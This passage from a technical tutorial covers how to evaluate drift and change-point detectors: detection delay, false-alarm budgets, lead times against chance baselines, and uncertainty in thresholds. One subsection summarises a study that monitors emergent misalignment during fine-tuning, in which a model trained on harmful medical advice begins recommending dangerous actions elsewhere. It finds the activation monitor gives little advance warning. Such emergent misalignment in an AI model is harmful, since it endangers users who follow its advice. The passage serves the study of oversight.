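The delay also depends on the data before the change. In the example, the sum was zero just before the onset. If it had been 0.6, as it was after hour 3, the same later scores would have triggered the alarm an hour sooner. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore judged detectors by their average delay for the least favourable onset time and the least favourable data before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls this the "worst-worst-case" delay and contrasts it with Pollak's milder measure, which averages over the earlier data and takes the worst case only over onset times.

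Lorden's main result concerns detectors with a very large ARL0, the mean wait for a first false alarm. As ARL0 grows, the ratio between the smallest possible worst-case delay and the following expression tends to one:

ln(ARL0) / D(f₁‖f₀)

D(f₁‖f₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx

This is the average of ℓ(x) after the change, or how much evidence of change each new observation provides. CUSUM achieves the bound in the same limit. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for this problem. Xie and colleagues add that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any ARL0.

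If the mean of normally distributed data rises by δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2. A rise of half a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.125, so the formula gives a delay of 6.91/0.125 ≈ 55 observations for an ARL0 of 1,000 and 9.21/0.125 ≈ 74 for an ARL0 of 10,000.

These figures are too high, because the limit ignores terms that still matter at such values of ARL0. A standard approximation for normally distributed data includes them:

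ARL0 ≈ (eʸ − y − 1)/D

worst-case delay ≈ (y + e⁻ʸ − 1)/D

Here y is the threshold b plus 1.17δ, because the sum usually overshoots the threshold a little. This gives delays of about 31 and 49 observations. At these values of ARL0, CUSUM's delays are well below Lorden's bound, although *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to language models, calls it a floor that no detector can beat.

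The formula is much better at predicting the extra delay from a stricter false-alarm budget. Raising ARL0 from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 18 observations to the delay under both calculations. In general, a tenfold increase in ARL0 adds about ln(10)/D, or 2.3/D, observations. This is because CUSUM's ARL0 grows exponentially with the threshold, while its delay grows only linearly (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022).

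Lowering the false-alarm rate adds more delay when the change is small. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, a tenfold increase in ARL0 adds about 74 observations to the detection delay. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the divergence is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.021, so the same increase in ARL0 adds about 110 labelled cases.

The delay also depends on the detector. The table gives each detector's average wait for an alarm after an hourly score rises by half a standard deviation, at the two false-alarm rates the bank compared earlier.

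| False alarms per year | ARL0 | Single-hour test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 100 hours | 29 hours | 15 hours |
| 2 | 4,380 hours | about 750 hours | 43 hours |

The stricter budget adds just over a day to the bank's detection delay with CUSUM, but a month with single-hour tests. The single-hour delay grows so much because an alarm requires a score 3.5 standard deviations above the old mean, and even after the shift only about one score in 750 is that high.

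These are averages, and single runs vary widely, so an evaluator needs many runs to measure a delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations later, much shorter than the average delay of about 250 given by the approximation above. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

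### When the assumptions fail

The optimality results assume that the distributions before and after the change are known, the observations are independent, and the change is abrupt. Deployed models rarely meet all three conditions.

A CUSUM designed for a half-standard-deviation shift, with an ARL0 of 1,000, takes about 135 observations on average to detect a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations. The sum still tends to fall after such a shift, by 0.025 per observation, so an alarm depends on a run of high scores. If the normal mean is really 0.1 instead of 0, ARL0 drops to about 330. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with every further step, ARL0 drops below 100.

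In *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, Mei (2006) fixes the detection delay for a given new distribution and minimises false alarms, whereas the usual approach fixes the false-alarm rate and minimises the delay. This suits an operator who knows how soon she has to act but is unsure exactly what normal data look like.

With gradual drift, there is no single new distribution to put into the formula. Suppose the mean rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 200 observations. The sum in the CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 tends to fall until the mean exceeds 0.25, which takes 100 observations. Ignoring random variation, it reaches the threshold about 183 observations after the onset, compared with 34 if the whole shift comes at once.

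In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with a different detector, which monitored a classifier's confidence in its predictions. They trained the classifier on images of nine of the ten handwritten digits, then fed it batches of 20 images in which the missing digit began to appear. Delays were longest when the new digit's share grew slowly, in one case by five percentage points every three batches.

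A long delay in that case is less serious than it sounds because at first only about one image in 20 showed the new digit. With gradual drift, an evaluator could also report how many errors the model made before the alarm.

### Plotting delay against false alarms

Most detectors have no formula for the trade-off between detection delay and false-alarm rate, so the evaluator has to measure it. Fawcett and Provost introduced a suitable graph in 1999, the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC). It resembles an ROC curve, but plots the average detection delay, instead of the detection rate, against the false-alarm rate.

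To build the curve, the evaluator runs the detector on many streams with known drift onsets and saves the scores. For each possible threshold, she counts the false alarms per month or year in the unchanged data and averages the time from each onset to the first alarm after it. Each threshold gives one point, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and delay on the vertical axis. Lower curves are better. A logarithmic horizontal axis helps because it makes CUSUM's curve close to a straight line, whose slope shows how much delay each tenfold cut in false alarms adds. If the detector resets after an alarm, she has to rerun it at each threshold, since the reset changes the later scores.

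The curve distinguishes between the two detectors in the AUROC section that had the same scores over ten changed days, but in opposite orders. At a threshold that only the highest score reaches, the detector with rising scores has a delay of nine days, and the one with falling scores has no delay.

As with AUROC, the area under the whole curve includes thresholds that nobody would use. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (Kulessa, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2021) tested methods for spotting disease outbreaks in daily patient records and measured only the area for false-alarm rates below 5%. Even 5% is far too high for a bank that tests daily and accepts two false alarms a year. The bank should read the delay at its accepted rate directly from the curve.

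### Delays that leave out the misses

If a detector never responds to a drift, there is no delay to measure, and many evaluators leave that drift out of the average delay. The example below has four drifts and a deadline of 20 days.

| | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Delay for drift A | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Delay for drift B | 2 days | 4 days | 5 days |
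| Delay for drift C | 6 days | 10 days | missed |
| Delay for drift D | 15 days | missed | missed |
| Average over detected drifts | 6 days | 5.3 days | 4 days |
| Average with misses counted as 20 days | 6 days | 9 days | 12 days |

Raising the threshold delays or prevents every detection, yet the average delay over detected drifts falls from 6 days to 4 because the drifts that took longest to find are now missed and no longer count toward the average. As a result, the detector seems to raise fewer alarms and also find drift sooner.

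Counting each miss as the full deadline fixes this. Kulessa and colleagues do so in their outbreak study, where they set the delay for a missed outbreak to its whole length, which is 14 days in their fully simulated data. But the result depends on the deadline. With a 60-day deadline, the high threshold's average would be 32 days instead of 12. The evaluator should set the deadline in advance and also report the number of misses, since an average of 12 days could also come from a detector that finds every drift after 12 days.

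Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, handles misses differently, comparing delay and false alarms at a fixed missed-alarm rate so that a method cannot improve its average delay by missing more faults. The dissertation studies blocked rain gauges, which are hard to detect because they report zero, the most common correct reading. It defines "false alarm rate" as the share of alarms that are false. This share depends on how often gauges become blocked, so the dissertation's curves may not apply to a network with fewer faults.

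Averages can also hide a few very late detections. In *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements*, Rosato, Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran 50 simulations of single outbreaks. Their best method had an average area under the AMOC curve of 0.164, with a standard deviation of 0.817. The area cannot be negative, so a standard deviation five times the average means a few simulations produced most of the total. The median and the slowest tenth of delays would show the late detections more clearly.

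### A threshold sweep in *KAISEN*

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) shows all of these effects in one experiment. A CUSUM monitor checked whether a medical risk model's error rates were drifting apart between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The monitor adds up how far the gap in error rates exceeds its normal average, minus a small allowance. All the data are synthetic, covering 16 diseases with three random seeds each, for a total of 48 runs. Each run has 40 windows of 1,200 patients, and the gap starts to widen at window 20.

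The researchers set the threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation (σ) of the gap in normal operation. The fourth column below is recalculated to count each miss as 20 windows, roughly the time left in the run.

| Threshold | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Mean lag in windows, detected shifts only | Mean lag in windows, with misses | False alarms | ARL0 in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
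| 4σ | 41 | 1.46 | 4.2 | 59 | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 | 2.50 | 5.4 | 27 | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 | 2.87 | 6.4 | 11 | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 4σ to 8σ cut false alarms by more than 80% but nearly doubled the mean lag for detected shifts, from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. Theory predicts that doubling the threshold doubles the lag. With missed shifts included, the lag rises from about 5,000 patients to 7,700. Roy and colleagues warn that the lag for detected shifts understates the downside of a strict threshold.

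The reported ARL0 values appear to be the average number of windows per false alarm, not the mean wait for the first one. Each of the 48 runs had only 12 windows in which the monitor could raise a false alarm, or 576 in total, and the values match 576 divided by the number of false alarms. The difference matters here because the false alarms were clustered. At 8σ, all 11 came from three of the 48 runs. If first false alarms came at a constant rate, the mean wait would be roughly 180 to 190 windows instead of the reported 52.

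The false alarms and misses also came from different simulated populations. At 6σ, one seed's population produced all 27 false alarms and no misses, while another's produced seven of the eight misses and no false alarms. Any one population shows hardly any of the smooth trade-off that appears when the results are pooled. A hospital like the first population would benefit from a higher threshold and one like the second from a lower one, though seven of the second population's shifts went undetected at all three thresholds. With only three seeds, the study shows that such differences can occur but not how common they are.

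### Putting a price on delay

An AMOC curve shows which combinations of false-alarm probability and detection delay are possible, but not which one to choose. Ackerman and colleagues ask whether a false-alarm probability of 0.05 with a delay of 7 batches is better than a probability of 0.03 with a delay of 10. The answer depends on how much harm false alarms and delays cause.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and c the cost of each batch of delay. Suppose that every run contains a drift and ends at the first alarm, so only runs without a false alarm have a delay. The expected costs are

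0.05F + 0.95 × 7c = 0.05F + 6.65c

0.03F + 0.97 × 10c = 0.03F + 9.70c

The first detector is cheaper if F is less than 3.05c/0.02, or about 153c. If a false alarm costs the bank $500 of an analyst's time and each batch of delay costs $10 in bad loans, F is 50c, so the first detector is cheaper. But if only one run in ten contains a drift, the expected cost of delay falls to a tenth and the break-even point falls to about 15c, so the second detector is cheaper at the same prices.

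Ackerman and colleagues combine false alarms, missed drifts and late detections in one loss score. A false alarm adds 1,000 points and a missed drift adds 250. A late detection adds between 0 and 250, and this penalty rises faster with delay when more of the images show the new digit. For an abrupt change after which a share p of the images show the new digit, a delay of m batches adds 250 × (1 − (1 + p)^(−m/2)) points, where m is zero for an alarm in the first changed batch. The score gives the following expected losses for their own question.

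| | 5% false alarms, delay 7 | 3% false alarms, delay 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of images new | 179 | 193 |
| All images new | 267 | 265 |
| A quarter of images new, false alarm costs 2,000 | 229 | 223 |

The first detector is better when a quarter of the images are new. When all the images are new, the two detectors almost tie, because both delays already incur nearly the same penalty as a miss. Doubling the false-alarm penalty makes the second detector better even when only a quarter of the images are new.

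Under the standard penalties, one false alarm counts as much as four missed drifts. That weighting may suit a team for which every alarm means an expensive retraining, but it would be hard to defend in a hospital. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that in septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with a drop in survival of about 7.6%. They also note that too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones, so each false alarm may do more harm as the number of them grows.

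Provost allowed for such differences by letting each user define how the benefit of a correct alarm depends on when it comes. An evaluator who prefers a single cost score should therefore state the costs behind it and report the false-alarm rate, misses and delays separately, so that operators with other costs can recalculate it. For comparing two detectors, the break-even cost ratio is often more useful than the scores, because an operator may be sure that a false alarm costs less than 150 batches of delay without knowing either cost exactly.

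## When is an alarm before the event an early warning?

To measure detection delay, an evaluator has to know when the drift began. Many real records contain only the date of the event it led to, such as the day a bank's scorecard fell below its accuracy limit or a factory machine broke down. The evaluator can still measure the lead time from the alarm to the event, but a long lead may come from a false alarm, like the one on day 8 in the scorecard example.

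### Choices behind a lead time

Suppose the scorecard's detector raises alarms on days 8, 14, 17, 18 and 19, and accuracy falls below the limit on day 20. The lead time depends on which alarm the evaluator counts.

| Alarm that counts | Day | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm of all | 8 | 12 days |
| First alarm in the 7 days before the event | 14 | 6 days |
| First alarm of the unbroken run that lasts until the event | 17 | 3 days |
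| Third alarm in a row | 19 | 1 day |
| Last alarm before the event | 19 | 1 day |

The right choice depends on what the bank does with an alarm. If an analyst investigates every alarm, the warning begins with the first one within a sensible period. If she waits for three in a row, and they come on days 17 to 19, she starts work on day 19. An evaluator who dates this persistent alarm from day 17 overstates the analyst's warning by two days.

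A horizon limits how long before the event an alarm can come and still count as correct, much as a detection window limits how long after the onset it can come. If a detector raises alarms on days 8 and 14 and the event occurs on day 20, extending the horizon from 7 days to 14 makes the first alarm correct and doubles the lead from 6 days to 12. A longer horizon can therefore increase the number of detected events, lengthen the average lead and reduce the number of false alarms without any change to the detector. A sensible horizon is the length of time operators would stay alert after an alarm.

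Some alarms come too late to be useful. *The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003) addresses this for methods that predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings. Each alarm starts a minimum notice period, followed by a second period, and the prediction is correct only if the seizure falls in the second. An implanted device may need only a few seconds' notice, while a patient who has to get out of a swimming pool needs longer. Likewise, if the bank needs two days to change its lending rules, the alarm on day 19 comes too late.

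Evaluators often leave missed events out of average lead times, as they do with average delays. Lead times are easier to correct, because the evaluator can count each missed event as zero without choosing a deadline. A detector that gives six days' warning of two events and misses eight others has an average lead time of 6 days over the events it detected, but 1.2 days over all ten.

Runs without an event have no lead time, so they are left out of the average lead time even if they are full of false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm on the first day of every run would have the longest possible average lead time. The evaluator needs runs without an event to see that these alarms carry no information.

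### What random alarms achieve

If the onset is unknown, the evaluator can't tell whether a particular alarm was a response to drift. She can, however, work out how well alarms unrelated to the data would do. Suppose such alarms come at random at an average rate of λ a day, and an event counts as predicted if at least one alarm comes in the H days before it. Divide those H days into n short intervals, each with a probability of λH/n of containing an alarm. The probability that none of them does is (1 − λH/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(−λH) as the intervals get shorter. This gives

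P(event predicted by chance) = 1 − e^(−λH)

The average lead, measured from the first alarm within the horizon, is

H − 1/λ + H/(e^(λH) − 1)

The table applies both formulas to a 7-day horizon. Its last column instead measures the lead from the last alarm before the event.

| Random alarms | Events "predicted" | Mean lead, first alarm | Mean lead, last alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 99.9% | 6.0 days | 1.0 day |
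| One every ten days | 50% | 3.9 days | 3.1 days |
| Two a year | 3.8% | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |

A detector that predicts nearly every event about six days ahead may therefore be worthless. Even at the bank's budget of two false alarms a year, the few random alarms that fall within the horizon before an event precede it by 3.5 days on average, half the horizon. With a 30-day horizon, the average would be about 15 days. Average lead within a fixed horizon is thus a poor measure of skill. The share of events predicted is a much better one, provided the evaluator compares it with the share that random alarms raised at the same rate would predict.

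Winterhalder and colleagues use the same formula as a minimum standard for seizure prediction. With one false alarm an hour and a 50-minute period in which the seizure should occur, random alarms "predict" 57% of seizures. Alarms at regular intervals "predict" 83%, because no two fall within the same 50 minutes.

They applied this standard to an existing prediction method, using 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients with 88 seizures. They allowed between one and 3.6 false alarms a day, and counted an alarm as correct if a seizure began within a 30-minute window starting five seconds after it. The method predicted between 21% and 42% of seizures, while random alarms at the same rates would predict only about 2% to 7%. The method seems to do clearly better than chance, but the comparison may favor it, because they adjusted its settings to maximize its sensitivity within the false-alarm limit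 and random alarms have no settings to adjust. Five seconds' notice is also far too short for a patient to act on.

### Clustered alarms and time in warning

*Targeted Event Detection* (Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban, 2010) compares detectors with an imaginary monkey that ignores the data and raises an alarm with probability α at every time step. The monkey raises at least one alarm in a window of W steps with probability 1 − (1 − α)^W. The paper's window follows the start of an event, but the same formula applies to a window before it. Real alarms tend to come in clusters, which makes it harder to compare a detector with the monkey.

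In a simulation with a 20-step window, Stuetzle and colleagues tested a detector based on a relative of the KS test. It was barely better than the monkey at very low false-alarm rates and worse at moderate ones. The test responded to the change, but neighbouring scores were correlated, so the detector often raised either several alarms in one window or none. When they drew fresh data for every step, which removed the correlation, the detector beat the monkey at every false-alarm rate.

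The way a detector's alarms cluster can greatly change how often one precedes an event by chance. Suppose two detectors with no predictive skill each flag 10% of days. The first flags days independently, so the chance of at least one flag in the 7 days before an event is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%. The second flags one block of 10 consecutive days in every 100. A 7-day window overlaps that block in 16 of its 100 possible positions, so the chance is 16%. The first detector therefore appears to predict about three times as many events as the second.

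An evaluator can compare the two detectors by measuring time in warning, the share of time during which an operator would be expecting an event. Suppose each alarm keeps the bank on alert for the next 7 days. The first detector then has the bank on alert on 52% of days and the second on 16%, the same as the shares of events they predict by chance. The shares match for any pattern of alarms, because an event that has an alarm in the 7 days before it is an event that falls within a warning. If the timing of events is unrelated to the alarms, the probability that an event falls within a warning equals the share of time in warning.

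Seizure researchers adopted this measure because the older figures were easy to inflate. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* notes that an arbitrary method could approach 100% sensitivity if seizures were frequent and the horizon long enough. In 2008, Snyder and colleagues proposed calculating a detector's advantage as its sensitivity minus that of a chance predictor that spends the same share of time in warning. A detector that predicts 60% of events while in warning 52% of the time has an advantage of 8 percentage points. One that predicts 40% while in warning 16% of the time has an advantage of 24 points and is probably better.

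If an alarm must also come some minimum time before the event, the chance rate is a little lower than the time in warning. In the example with independent flags, requiring at least two days' notice leaves six days on which an alarm counts, so random alarms predict 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of events, while the bank is still on alert on 52% of days.

An evaluation with few events needs a significance test. Suppose a detector that is in warning 40% of the time predicts all three events in a test, each a week ahead. A chance predictor that is in warning equally often would do the same with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* uses the general form of this calculation, the binomial probability of predicting at least n of N events by chance.

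The binomial test assumes that events are independent. Seizures often come in groups, and *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data* reports that the later seizures in a group are much easier to predict than the first. The same could happen with a model whose accuracy hovers around the limit and falls below it five times in a month. A rule that put the bank on alert for a week after each fall would predict most of the later ones. The evaluator can either count only falls that follow a long stable period or compare the detector with this rule as a baseline.

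Another approach keeps the detector's alarms as they are and moves the events. *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* describes placing each seizure at a random time in the seizure-free recording and recomputing the sensitivity. After many repetitions, the evaluator can see how often the sensitivity for randomly placed seizures is at least as high as for the real ones. This needs no assumption about how alarms cluster, but moving each event separately breaks up groups of events. Shifting the whole sequence of events by the same random amount would preserve those groups.

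### A lead time that measured the length of the run

A lead time can also come from the design of the test. In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, Sánchez Andreu (2026) re-examines a result from the first version of his preprint. He had tested a detector on vibration data from 17 bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly, each run until it wore out. The detector used a neural network to describe the vibrations and measured how far each new description was from the reference data. He reported a median lead time of 190 minutes.

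The test skipped the first 5% of each bearing's lifetime and used the next 15% as reference data, so monitoring began at 20%. Fifteen of the 17 warnings came within a minute of that point, and the other two came within five minutes. The median alarm came at 20.19% of the bearing's lifetime.

If every alarm comes at about 20% of a bearing's lifetime L, every lead is about 0.8L, and the bearings that last longest have the longest leads. The rank correlation between lead and lifetime was 1.000, so both put the bearings in the same order. The median lead of 190 minutes therefore mostly reflects a median lifetime of about four hours (190/0.8 ≈ 238 minutes). An alarm that went off as soon as monitoring began, whatever the data, would have given slightly longer leads. Nobody could run this test on a working bearing, because the end of the reference period depends on when the bearing will fail.

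Sánchez Andreu then repeated the test on nine bearings with reference periods fixed in minutes. A bearing counted as a success if the detector raised no false alarm in an early part of the monitored record and raised a persistent alarm later. He ran the same test with ten simple measures of a signal, such as its average strength and its peak.

| | Original test | Fixed reference period, neural network | Fixed reference period, simple measures |
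|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes | not comparable | 6 | 9 |
| Median lead | 190 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 74 minutes |

The last two medians cover successes only. Counting the neural network's three failures as zero could only lower its median or leave it unchanged.

The drop from 190 minutes to 1.5 is good evidence that the original lead was an artefact. The 74-minute lead is harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't record when each fault began, so some of it may come from alarms raised while the bearing was still sound. A timer that went off just after the early period would also have succeeded on all nine bearings. The score from the simple measures rose almost steadily with time (its median rank correlation with time was 0.969), which could mean that it measures wear well or that it mostly reflects elapsed time. Data from bearings stopped well before failure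 would help to distinguish these explanations.

Tests of drift detectors can have the same flaw. Suppose an evaluator ends each stream at the event and uses the first fifth as reference data. One model fails after 100 days and another after 1,000. A useless detector that raises an alarm on the first day of monitoring has leads of 79 and 799 days. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the length of the reference period before she looks at the events. She can also check whether leads rise with the length of the stream, and compare them with the leads of a rule that always raises an alarm on the first day of monitoring.

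### An accurate monitor with no lead

A monitor can be very accurate and still give no advance warning. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, a problem that can arise when developers train a language model further on a narrow task. For example, a model trained on harmful medical advice may start to recommend dangerous actions on unrelated subjects. The researchers measured this by asking the model 72 questions and having another model grade the answers, which is expensive to repeat throughout training.

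Their monitor uses the model's internal activations instead. Before training, they find seven directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) and measure how far its average activations have moved along each direction. A regression fitted on earlier training runs converts the seven shifts into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm when this prediction exceeds 6%, and the event is the first checkpoint where the measured share exceeds 6%.

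On 468 checkpoints from 36 new training runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.989. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The event occurred in 24 of the runs.

| First alarm compared with the event | Runs |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| Later | 4 |

The median lead was zero and the mean was +0.4 steps, which over 24 runs totals about 10 steps, or a single checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a lightweight way to decide when to run the full evaluation, not as a consistent advance warning.

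The result is less surprising given that the regression estimates the share of misaligned answers at the current checkpoint. A perfect estimate would cross 6% at the same time as the measured share, so its lead would be zero. A lower alarm threshold, or a regression trained to predict a later checkpoint, might give some advance warning, but would probably also raise more false alarms.

The timing is also imprecise. A lead of less than 10 steps can appear as zero because measurements were taken only at checkpoints. With at most 72 graded answers per checkpoint, one answer changes the measured share by at least 1.4 percentage points, so chance can move the event to a neighbouring checkpoint. The largest average lead for any combination of model and dataset that Nghiem and colleagues single out was 10 steps, over three runs of Meta's LLaMA model on risky financial advice, which is too little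 to show that the monitor reliably gives early warning there.

The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs without an event. All five false positives came in runs that later crossed the limit. They are errors when alarms are scored by checkpoint, but might count as early warnings when scored by run.

An alarm with no lead can still be valuable if the operator would otherwise find out much later. If the scorecard's detector raised its alarm on day 20, the day accuracy fell, the bank would learn of the drop about a year sooner than it would from loan outcomes. So besides the lead, an evaluator can report how much sooner the alarm reveals the problem than the operator's existing method does.

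### Warnings within a false-alarm budget

The most informative tests fix the number of false alarms, then measure how far ahead of the event the alarm comes and what share of events are predicted. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) does this for 350 US stocks between 2004 and 2011. The event is the start of a period in which a stock's price is accelerating too fast for a random walk, according to a statistical test. Each day, a model estimates how likely such a period is to start within the next 5, 10 or 20 trading days.

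Singh chose thresholds on earlier data to allow 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per stock per year, then applied them unchanged to five later periods. He merged alerts for the same stock within five days and measured the lead from the earliest alert within the horizon. The table gives the results for one version of the model. The two columns for random alerts are recalculated from the actual false-alert rate r and the horizon h in trading days. The share of events is 1 − e^(−rh/252), and the lead is (h + 1)/2, the average when alerts are rare.

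| Horizon (days) | False alerts per stock-year, target | Actual | Events predicted | By random alerts | Median lead (days) | Lead of random alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 4.0% | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.3% | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.47 | 31.5% | 2.9% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.01 | 45.4% | 14.7% | 10.6 | 10.5 |

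The lead times are about what rare random alerts would give, and they grow with the horizon much as random lead times do, so on their own they are no evidence that the model can predict anything. The share of events predicted is much better evidence. With a 10-day horizon, it is five to seven times the chance rate. Extending the horizon from 5 days to 20 nearly triples the median lead time, but the ratio of the share predicted to the chance rate falls from 11 to three.

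The chance rates are probably too low, because they treat each merged alert as a single moment. If every alert at the loosest 10-day setting lasted 10 days, random alerts would predict about 12% of events instead of 6.3%, still far below 42.5%. Stocks also tend to move together, so a few turbulent weeks could account for many of the successes, and there were only five test periods.

Beating random alerts also doesn't show that the model is better than a simple rule. With the 10-day horizon, ranking stocks by their price rise over the past 60 days gave an AUROC of 0.641, while a version of the model trained on all the data had 0.619. The model had the higher average precision, a form of AUPRC, at 0.0217 against 0.0162. Singh doesn't report how many events the price rule would predict within the same false-alert budget, which would be the most useful comparison for an operator choosing between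 the two. The operator would also have to decide whether they could handle the alerts, since 1.64 false alerts per stock per year comes to about 574 a year across all 350 stocks, or more than two every trading day.

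## Why do thresholds set on calibration data miss their false-alarm target?

In the stock-market study, thresholds chosen on earlier data missed their false-alert targets by up to about a quarter on later data. The miss was far larger in one of Sánchez Andreu's tests on bearings, where a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of normal data flagged 16.58%.

Most such thresholds are set the same way. Suppose the bank computes a score every hour. It collects the scores from 1,000 normal hours, about six weeks, and uses the tenth highest as its threshold. About 1% of the calibration scores are at least that high, so the bank expects a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, or one every 100 hours on average.

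### Luck in the calibration sample

A different six weeks of calibration data would have given a different tenth-highest score, and so a different threshold. A threshold's true false-alarm rate is the share of all normal hours, past and future, that would score above it. The bank can't observe this rate, but it can work out how much the rate varies from one calibration sample to another.

For any normal hour, let u be the share of all normal hours with a higher score. If the scores are continuous, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The hour with the tenth-highest score has the tenth-smallest u, and this u is the threshold's true false-alarm rate. The k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a beta distribution, which gives

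true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The true false-alarm rate averages k/(n + 1) across calibration samples, or 10/1,001 for the bank, which is very close to the 1% target. But its 5–95% range is 0.54% to 1.57%, or 48 to 137 false alarms a year instead of the expected 88. The true rate is above 1% in 46% of calibration samples.

This result holds for independent scores from any continuous distribution. The relative spread is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration scores that reach the threshold. With 10,000 scores and the threshold set at the hundredth highest, the target would still be 1%, but the range would narrow to about 0.84–1.17%.

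Testing a threshold on fresh data adds more noise. If the bank tested its threshold on another 1,000 normal hours, it would usually get between 4 and 18 false alarms, so a count of 17 would not prove that anything was wrong with the method. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) similarly notes that a threshold's statistical guarantee covers repeated calibration samples and allows a small probability of failure, so the false-alarm rate in a single test can still exceed the target.

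### An average wait that looks safe

For independent tests, ARL0 is one divided by the false-alarm rate. Averaging it over the beta distribution gives

average run length = n/(k − 1) = 1,000/9 ≈ 111 hours

About 46% of thresholds have a mean wait before a false alarm of less than the 100-hour target, and one in 20 has a mean wait below 64 hours. The average across all thresholds is still above 100 hours because a few have, by chance, very long waits.

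With less data, the average run length can be meaningless. Suppose the bank has only 100 calibration scores and uses the highest as its threshold. The true false-alarm rate still averages about 1%, but n/(k − 1) becomes 100/0, and the average run length across such thresholds is infinite. Yet half of these thresholds have a mean run length below 145 hours, and one in 20 has a mean below 34 hours.

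The conditional run length is the mean wait for a false alarm given one particular calibration sample. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) defines run length this way because its detector compares all new data with the same random reference sample. The conditional run length is the relevant measure for a bank, which calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. An average over calibration samples would suit a vendor who installs the detector at hundreds of banks and cares only about the total number of false alarms.

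Published checks often report only results averaged over calibration sets. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) simulates 2,000 normal streams, each with its own calibration set. With sets of 30 points and a target run length of 300, the alarm times were distributed much like those of a detector that knew the true average of the normal data. With smaller sets, some alarms came earlier. Because each stream had a new calibration set, the simulation can't show whether some sets would repeatedly cause early alarms.

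In *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, a preprint on short production runs, Tran (2026) finds that 100 or more calibration subgroups (small batches of measurements) keep the bias in average run length near 1%. This average bias does not show how far individual charts are from the target. Tran also ends every run after a fixed number of inspections, which limits how much charts with unusually long runs can raise the average.

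ARL0 can vary widely even with 100 calibration values. For the earlier CUSUM with an ARL0 of 1,000, an error of 0.1 standard deviations in the normal mean reduced ARL0 to about 330. That is one standard error if the bank estimates the mean from 100 independent scores, so about one bank in six would have an ARL0 of 330 or less. The same error in the other direction would raise ARL0 to about 3,700.

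Manufacturers have long known about this problem. They call calibration Phase I and live monitoring Phase II. Jiang and Yang (2026) note in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* that limits estimated from a finite reference sample remain uncertain, although later decisions often treat them as fixed.

### Too few extreme scores

The bank allows two false alarms a year, so each hourly test can have a false-alarm probability of only 0.023%. On average, 1,000 normal hours contain 0.23 scores above the threshold that gives this rate, and about 80% of calibration samples of that size contain none. From a sample with none, the bank can tell only that the threshold should be somewhere above the highest score.

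If the bank uses the highest calibration score as its threshold, the true false-alarm rate averages 1/1,001, or about nine false alarms a year. The bank would need half a year of calibration data (4,379 hours) to bring that average down to two a year, and the 5–95% range would still be 0.1 to 6 a year. Using the tenth-highest score would narrow the range, but the bank would then need five years of normal data to average two a year.

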